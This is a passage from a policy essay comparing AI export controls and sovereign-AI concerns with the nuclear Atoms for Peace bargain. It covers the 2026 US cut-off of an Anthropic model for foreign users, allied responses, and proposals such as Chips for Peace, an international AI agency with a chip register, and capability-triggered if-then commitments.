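The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said within two days that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

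The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France a few days later. Diplomats told Reuters that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued that shared access was in both Europe's and America's interest because their financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A weakness in a European bank's software can also cause problems in America.

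Governments' actions since then are harder to establish than their statements. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), Reiners writes that the European Union and Canada were looking to strengthen their bargaining power together and explore alternatives to American AI. In December the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) linked American export limits to a European push for technological independence, with €1.85 billion to attract talent and fund research. But the European Union also moved closer to Washington in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, while Fable was still switched off.

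Some of the spending that looks like a response to the order predates it. On 4 June, eight days before the order, Carney launched Canada's $2.3 billion AI strategy, which includes computing power under national control, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

### Sovereign AI before the shutdown

Governments call this aim "sovereign AI", meaning roughly that a country controls the models, data and computing power it relies on. Four days after the order, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described a worldwide rush towards it. The rush was already well under way in February, when *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries, up from about 40 in roughly 30 countries in 2024.

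Chavez argued that many of these governments were protecting themselves against Washington as much as against anyone else. The Trump administration also promised sovereign AI, but by this it meant that a partner could decide how to set up and use an American system on its own soil. The chips, the best models and much of the cloud software would still depend on American companies and American permission. No official had promised that supply would continue if policy changed.

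CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (Scanlon and Chilukuri, April 2026) proposed that the export programme give buyers better protection for their data, services that could survive a disaster, open-weight models and a real role for local firms. It acknowledged that fears of an American "kill switch" might be overblown, but two months later the US government used something very like one.

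Of their four proposals, only open weights would have kept a model running in June, and users would have had to accept a weaker one. Encryption that hides a ministry's data from the cloud company doesn't help when the model itself is unavailable. Backup data centres in other countries protect against fires and missiles, and the authors rightly cite Iranian strikes that knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, but the same letter would have applied to every backup.

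Reiners still thinks the fear is exaggerated. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a security report, and Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. The events of those 18 days support this view, since the government asked Anthropic for promises and asked allied governments for nothing. Allies may still have reason to worry, because a hospital can lose its software even when Washington isn't trying to pressure its country.

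Building a replacement is slow and expensive. European AI companies have fallen behind, and Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Chinese open-weight models are quicker to adopt, but they may not stay available either. CNAS has since reported that Beijing announced draft export controls, which may be a sign that it is less willing to let companies publish weights.

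### How quickly each kind of supply ends

India had eight years between its nuclear test and the French deal to argue, ration fuel and find another seller, whereas Fable's foreign users had less than an evening to respond.

| What the supplier provides | How soon a cut-off hurts | What the recipient keeps | How supply resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Within hours | Its own data and past results | Within about a day, as in June |
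| Reactor fuel | Months or years, depending on stocks | The reactor and any used fuel it has not returned | After a new licence, manufacture and shipping |
| AI chips | Gradually, as chips age or demand grows | Working chips | With a new order |
| Downloaded weights | Never, for that version | The whole model | No need |

Cutting off reactor fuel took effect slowly, which made it a clumsy way to apply pressure, but the delay helped both sides. A recipient with a year's fuel in store could negotiate without losing electricity. The supplier could threaten in stages, and its courts and legislature had time to object, as the American Congress did over Tarapur.

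A hosted model is much easier to switch off and on again. A government that acts on bad information can reverse the decision in a day, which makes the threat more usable, but officials may therefore use it more readily and with less evidence. The June shutdown was completely reversible technically, but its effect on how foreign buyers judge American suppliers may last much longer.

### When a threat starts to cost more than it gains

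A recipient will pay for an alternative when the loss it expects from a cut-off is greater than the alternative's price:

p × L > K

A government will build a fallback if its expected loss from a cut-off exceeds the cost of the fallback. The expected loss is the chance of a cut-off during the years the government is planning for, multiplied by what the cut-off would cost it. Suppose a cut-off would cost $400 million and a fallback would cost $60 million. The government will build the fallback if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 15 per cent. If one shutdown raises its estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises from $40 million to $80 million, and it builds the fallback.

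Once the recipient has a fallback, the supplier has less leverage. If the fallback reduces the recipient's loss in a cutoff from $400 million to $100 million, the threat of a cutoff is a quarter as strong, and it stays that way even if the supplier behaves perfectly afterwards.

K, the cost of having an alternative to the supplier, explains much of the difference between the two technologies. An enrichment plant cost so much that most countries kept buying from one supplier or another after 1974. A government might spend $8 million to keep a downloaded model ready on a few servers, and on the same figures a 2 per cent chance of a cut-off would justify that. Threats to cut off hosted models therefore lose their force sooner, unless the supplier's newest model can do something valuable that no downloadable one can.

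Two episodes are enough to show that a friendly supplier can suddenly change its terms and that its partners notice, but not how much independence a given cut-off causes. The oil crisis was pushing countries towards energy independence in 1974 whatever the Atomic Energy Commission did, and in 2026 Canada and Europe were already in trade disputes with Washington. Historians also remember the shipments that failed to arrive better than the thousands that came on time. And less than six months after the June order, even a government determined to build its own data centres would have made little visible progress.

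The episodes also happened for different reasons. In 1974 the Americans ran out of capacity, and in June 2026 they were worried about one company's safeguards. Only the 1978 Act was meant to change what recipients did. Even so, partners drew much the same conclusion each time, probably because an unpredictable cut-off is a risk to them whatever its cause.

### Promising not to cut off supply

A supplier can make itself more dependable by saying in advance when it will stop supplying. The 1978 Act also required the president to look for ways to guarantee fuel to countries that kept to the rules. In 2019, the IAEA opened a bank in Kazakhstan that holds up to 90 tons of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. A member with a good safeguards record can buy from the bank if its usual supply fails for political reasons. The bank is small, but the condition is sensible because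 it limits protection to countries that keep their promises.

For AI exports, Chavez similarly suggests clear terms for suspending a service and a right to move to another system if the company or American policy changes. In Canada, the law professor Geist (2026) wants a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, get access ahead of other allies. Both proposals would mainly stop Washington from cutting off customers that had done nothing wrong, while still letting it act against a customer that misused a model.

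American officials would have to give up some freedom to act quickly, and so far they have not wanted to. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, guaranteed access to American chips and models was first on the list. According to Reiners, Viola went home without even an informal promise.

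## Proposals to copy the bargain for AI, and the case against them

The United States exports AI without asking much of recipient governments or promising them continued supply. In a full sharing bargain, recipients would accept limits and could count on supply as long as they complied. The best-known proposal for such a bargain is "Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published in July 2024.

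### Chips for Peace

Members of the agreement would make three commitments. Each would regulate the most advanced AI on its territory to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. And members would jointly keep dangerous systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

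Safety rules, chip controls and shared benefits would not last long without one another. Safety rules slow developers down, so a country that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't, unless the laxer country cannot get the chips. Poorer countries have little reason to support a chip cartel that offers them nothing, so shared benefits give them a reason to join. Sharing AI without safety rules would spread its dangers along with its benefits.

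The agreement would let each country regulate a model as it liked if tests found no seriously dangerous capabilities in it. A member's army could therefore use such a model to translate documents or plan deliveries. O'Keefe's proposal requires a line between dangerous and harmless models instead of one between civil and military use.

The benefits could include subsidised use of hosted models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start. Some people in poorer countries feel that programmes such as the IAEA's have fallen short, and the plan may have to compete with Chinese aid that comes with fewer conditions.

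Member states would negotiate common safety standards, a central body would issue them, and each government would apply them at home. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

The most important concern here is O'Keefe's warning that a recipient could leave with the compute and the weights. The benefits should be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but these aims conflict. A hosted model leaves the recipient dependent on the provider, while weights and chips keep working after the recipient is expelled.

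The plan also needs suppliers to act together. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. But in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of another writer's forecasts, Dubach found that no coordinated democratic coalition had formed and that export controls had loosened. Washington has since tightened its rules on rented chips and brought more partners into Pax Silica, but neither step commits anyone to common safety rules.

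O'Keefe also thinks the plan would work best if private companies did most of the advanced development and governments regulated them in good faith. The Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on military use, which is a reason to doubt that governments would readily restrict their own use of AI.

### An AI agency backed by control of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, much like the IAEA. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards, though a state could regain access by complying.

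Belfield would build this up in stages. First, each advanced chip would get a unique identity in a register, which could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip, and the last recorded holder would have to answer for it if it went missing. Auditors would make random checks. Later chips could have built-in controls, such as location checks or a requirement for regular permission to keep running.

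Another built-in control would limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it hard to link thousands of them for a large training run. A supplier could sell such chips to countries it did not trust with ordinary ones. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to low-enriched reactor fuel, because a hospital could still run models on the chips. However, a small number of these chips would also be enough to adapt an existing model for military use.

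Belfield argues that AI suppliers are in some ways better placed than nuclear suppliers were. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Controls on advanced AI chips would also leave most of the chip trade unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

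Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and ways of training models with fewer chips. It could also antagonise China and divide the world into states allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not. In 2024 Belfield considered smuggling relatively insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with the later estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years. Belfield also expected the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits. Both have since won approval to buy advanced American chips without joining any such agreement, so joining one now would mean accepting new limits on access they already have.

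### What a state loses by leaving

Belfield responds to the problem of defection by arguing that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a state cut off from them soon falls behind.

Belfield's own projection gives a rough idea of how quickly a departing state's data centre would fall behind. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. That is a 10,000-fold increase over seven years, or about 3.7 times a year. If a state left the agreement with a data centre just big enough for a leading training run, after one year the data centre could do only about 27 per cent of the computing that a leading run then required, after two years 7 per cent, and after three years 2 per cent.

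Expulsion is a severe penalty for a state that wants to compete with the leading developers. The threat is weakest against a government that wants one dangerous capability, such as attacking power grids, and doesn't mind being behind in everything else. Its data centre can still do as many operations as before, and better training methods will let it do more with them.

### Limits that depend on test results

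Hatz and her co-author credit Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA and norms of nuclear cooperation, but say it also sped up proliferation in some cases and hardened Cold War divisions. They see three obstacles to repeating it with AI. First, it is hard to say what a recipient should give up, because AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material and there is no reliable way to verify that advanced AI is safe. Second, competition makes it hard for the leading countries to convince others that they will put safety first. Third, withholding chips could deepen international divisions and even provoke an arms race.

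One proposal is to move the limits from hardware to dangerous capabilities, using "if-then commitments". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place. A supplier might promise, for example, that if a model can break into well-defended networks, it will keep the weights to itself and check every customer. Until tests showed that ability, it could share the model freely.

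Such a commitment avoids arguments about whether a use is civil or military, and the same trigger can apply to American and Chinese models. But it depends on finding the capability before anyone publishes the weights, so the tests would also have to cover capabilities users could add through fine-tuning.

In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment paper judged that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks, and presented the commitments as preparation for when they could. By October 2026 a downloadable Chinese model could turn published browser fixes into working attacks. Negotiators setting a trigger based on cyberattack capability might now find that some freely available models already meet it.

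These commitments also barely cover data centres, because a chip has no capabilities to test until somebody runs a model on it. They would need a penalty for states that ignored a trigger, and withholding chips is the obvious candidate. In practice, O'Keefe's plan overlaps a good deal with this one, since it also relies on tests to decide which models need restrictions.

### Bargains that require a lead, or a halt

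Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a much tougher version of the bargain. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, block its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy, an exchange he called "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'". The coalition would not limit itself to peaceful uses, and recipients would mainly give political support in return.

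The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and argues that it would be disastrous. If China responded by racing too, both sides would cut corners on safety, and whichever side first built AI that matched human abilities would not know how to control it. Tegmark would instead promote "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, under national safety standards. This might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would not prevent military use of shared AI, because Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI.

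*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current safe uses. The leading countries would have to stop as well, so poorer countries could not complain that the limits applied only to them. But the agreement would require far more of the United States and China than Eisenhower's programme required of the nuclear powers, which went on building bombs.

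### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear model altogether in their 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it has no essential input that suppliers can withhold, and that its military value is a matter of degree.

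They argue that AI is more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of fission is the bomb, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but so does awarding more physics doctorates, which governments don't regulate as they regulate weapons.

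Defenders can reply that they want to restrict only a small part of AI, and that a widely useful technology gives suppliers more to offer. Many countries had little use for a research reactor, while almost any government can use a good language model. But that usefulness also makes a supplier's refusal more harmful to ordinary people, and so harder to justify.

On **withholding**, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They think uranium and plutonium met that condition but chips do not, because smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents, and better methods reduce the number needed.

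This makes nuclear technology sound easier to control than it was. India and South Africa had their own uranium, and by 1955 engineers could learn from published literature how to build a plutonium separation plant. Suppliers had more control over plants, specialised equipment and enriched fuel than over the raw material. Advanced chips are fairly similar to the items that suppliers could control better.

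Belfield is also partly concerned with different models from Horowitz and Kahn. He wants to control who can train the next leading model, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Horowitz and Kahn are more concerned with models that are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If free, open models can do those jobs, they argue, states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. China's chip shortage supports Belfield, while the gap of only a few months between open and closed models supports Horowitz and Kahn. Chip controls can therefore do more about dangers that appear only in the newest models than about dangers that open models already pose.

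Horowitz and Kahn say that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's **military value** depends on how good it is. They allow that "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says such an advantage might involve a system that could override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command network. A state that had such a system would be very unlikely to share its weights, so any bargain would have to rely on hosted services or other benefits.

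Short of that, a bargain is still possible even if AI gives a gradual advantage. Governments already attach conditions to exports of tanks and aircraft, whose value is also a matter of degree, though small breaches are harder to punish.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products and services that many people already use. Such standards suit a medical AI system, because the hospital and the manufacturer both want it to work safely. They do much less to stop a government from using AI to attack its neighbour. Belfield notes that the aviation organization has no nonproliferation regime behind it, while the IAEA has the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

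### The case that sharing AI is more dangerous

Some people conclude that sharing AI is more dangerous than sharing reactors was, because the line between civil and military AI is blurred. A general-purpose model or data centre has military value as soon as it arrives, and the recipient can use it for military purposes without the supplier knowing. A peaceful-use pledge would therefore mainly restrain governments that already intended to keep it.

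This is a good argument against relying on a pledge. It shows that sharing is dangerous only if the recipient also gains something it could not easily have got elsewhere and the extra military ability is harmful. An ally that translates intercepted messages faster gains a military advantage, but the supplier may welcome it.

Even a pledge that nobody can fully check may be worth having, because it gives the supplier an agreed reason to stop deliveries, provided the wording is clearer than India's promise of "peaceful purposes". If a state broke a promise not to attack power grids, for example, the victims would notice even if no inspector had seen the preparations. The supplier would still have to establish who was responsible and whether its model had helped.

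### The case that the nuclear bargain is less relevant

Others draw the opposite practical lesson from the same blurred line and argue that suppliers would do better to use ordinary trade law, product standards and security rules than to negotiate a grand bargain. Nuclear suppliers could ask for limits because they controlled things a recipient needed, and because everyone knew which weapon the limits were meant to prevent. AI has no single weapon to forbid, and a recipient that dislikes one supplier's conditions can often find a substitute.

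Some supporters of the analogy have long accepted part of this criticism. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) proposed sharing AI for agriculture and medicine with countries that joined global controls. But Roberts thought AI code was already too widely available for a ban on transfers to be the guiding principle, and put more weight on norms such as human control over weapons.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that everything has a substitute. Many models do, but 100,000 advanced chips do not yet. Suppliers could also forbid several specific uses of AI, even without a single weapon to ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an easier task because it could concentrate on one kind of weapon.

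### Whether both can be true

The two arguments conflict when they are applied to the same item at the same time. Giving a recipient a model adds little danger if the recipient can already download an equally good one, but the supplier has something to bargain with if the recipient can't. If a free equivalent of a leading model will appear in four months, handing over the weights today gives the recipient a four-month head start, which might matter greatly during a war but very little otherwise.

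But danger and bargaining power don't always go together. If a company publishes a model that is better at cyberattacks than any other free model, it creates a new danger and gives up any chance to set enforceable conditions, so both arguments hold. The table applies them to different kinds of sharing.

| What the supplier shares | "More dangerous" | "Less relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres with advanced chips | Applies strongly, because the chips are scarce and their use is hard to see | Applies weakly, because few suppliers can replace them |
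| Unpublished weights given to one government | Applies until free models are as good | Applies more as free models catch up |
| Weights published for everyone | Applies if the model can do harm that other free models cannot | Applies strongly, because nobody has to accept conditions |
| Hosted model | Applies less, because the supplier can monitor use and stop it | Applies to abilities that free models already have |
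| Narrow application, such as crop planning | Hardly applies | Applies strongly, because ordinary product rules are enough |

A nuclear-style bargain therefore makes most sense for large data centres and unpublished weights. Many developing countries would get more immediate use from hosted services and narrow applications such as crop-planning tools, but asking them to accept inspections in return for these would be hard to justify.

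### How officials and analysts used the comparison in 2026

Officials have mostly invoked the Manhattan Project rather than Atoms for Peace. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in government rhetoric and policy debate. Her examples include a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and the US energy secretary's 2025 description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Because the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to build the first bomb, these comparisons encourage a race and don't address sharing.

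Gibbons focuses more on who makes the decisions. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may use to cause great harm. She quotes two experts who argued in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

That is true of weapons but less true of civil nuclear technology. The United States published its method of separating plutonium in the 1950s and could not take it back. But anyone who read it still had to build a plant, while someone who downloads a model needs only computers to run it. A company can also publish weights without waiting for a treaty, so governments that wanted an AI bargain would first have to control their own companies.

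In 2026, American officials promoting AI exports described the technology's benefits in terms closer to Eisenhower's. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, urged developing countries to use AI in health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services. Eisenhower's speech had named medicine, agriculture and electricity.

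The resemblance largely ends there, because Washington no longer asks recipients to promise peaceful use. Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing and Standards to Power Global AI Adoption* contrasts the American approach with proposals for centralised international oversight. It quotes Kratsios saying that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology".

### Mechanisms without probabilities

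Hatz reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the atom, and others cover military strategy, international agreements or domestic safety rules. Only a few start from Atoms for Peace, so the popularity of nuclear comparisons in general is not evidence for copying its bargain.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It can provide concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious ideas seem worth discussing. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will reject any agreement that appears to lock in American superiority. One group of researchers has adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty into an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI while setting rules on its use and sharing its benefits.

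Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history or theory and also made recommendations for AI. A study that found nothing useful in the nuclear record would probably have been excluded. The 43 works in her review are therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but only weak evidence of how often it leads to sound advice.

The nuclear precedent also cannot show how likely an AI bargain is to succeed. The world has had one global nuclear regime, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Suppose an analyst counts that regime as one success in one attempt, and starts out treating every possible success rate as equally likely. The standard calculation gives a second attempt a two-thirds chance of success, but the range that is 95 per cent likely to contain the true rate runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. If the analyst counts the nuclear regime as a failure,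 the estimate falls to one-third. Both estimates assume that AI and nuclear technology are similar enough to count as two attempts at the same thing, which Horowitz and Kahn dispute.

Better numbers would have to come from experience with AI. One idea from nuclear history is to keep a register of chips and send inspectors to check it. To learn how well that works, a supplier could try it in one country and count how many registered chips the inspectors fail to find.
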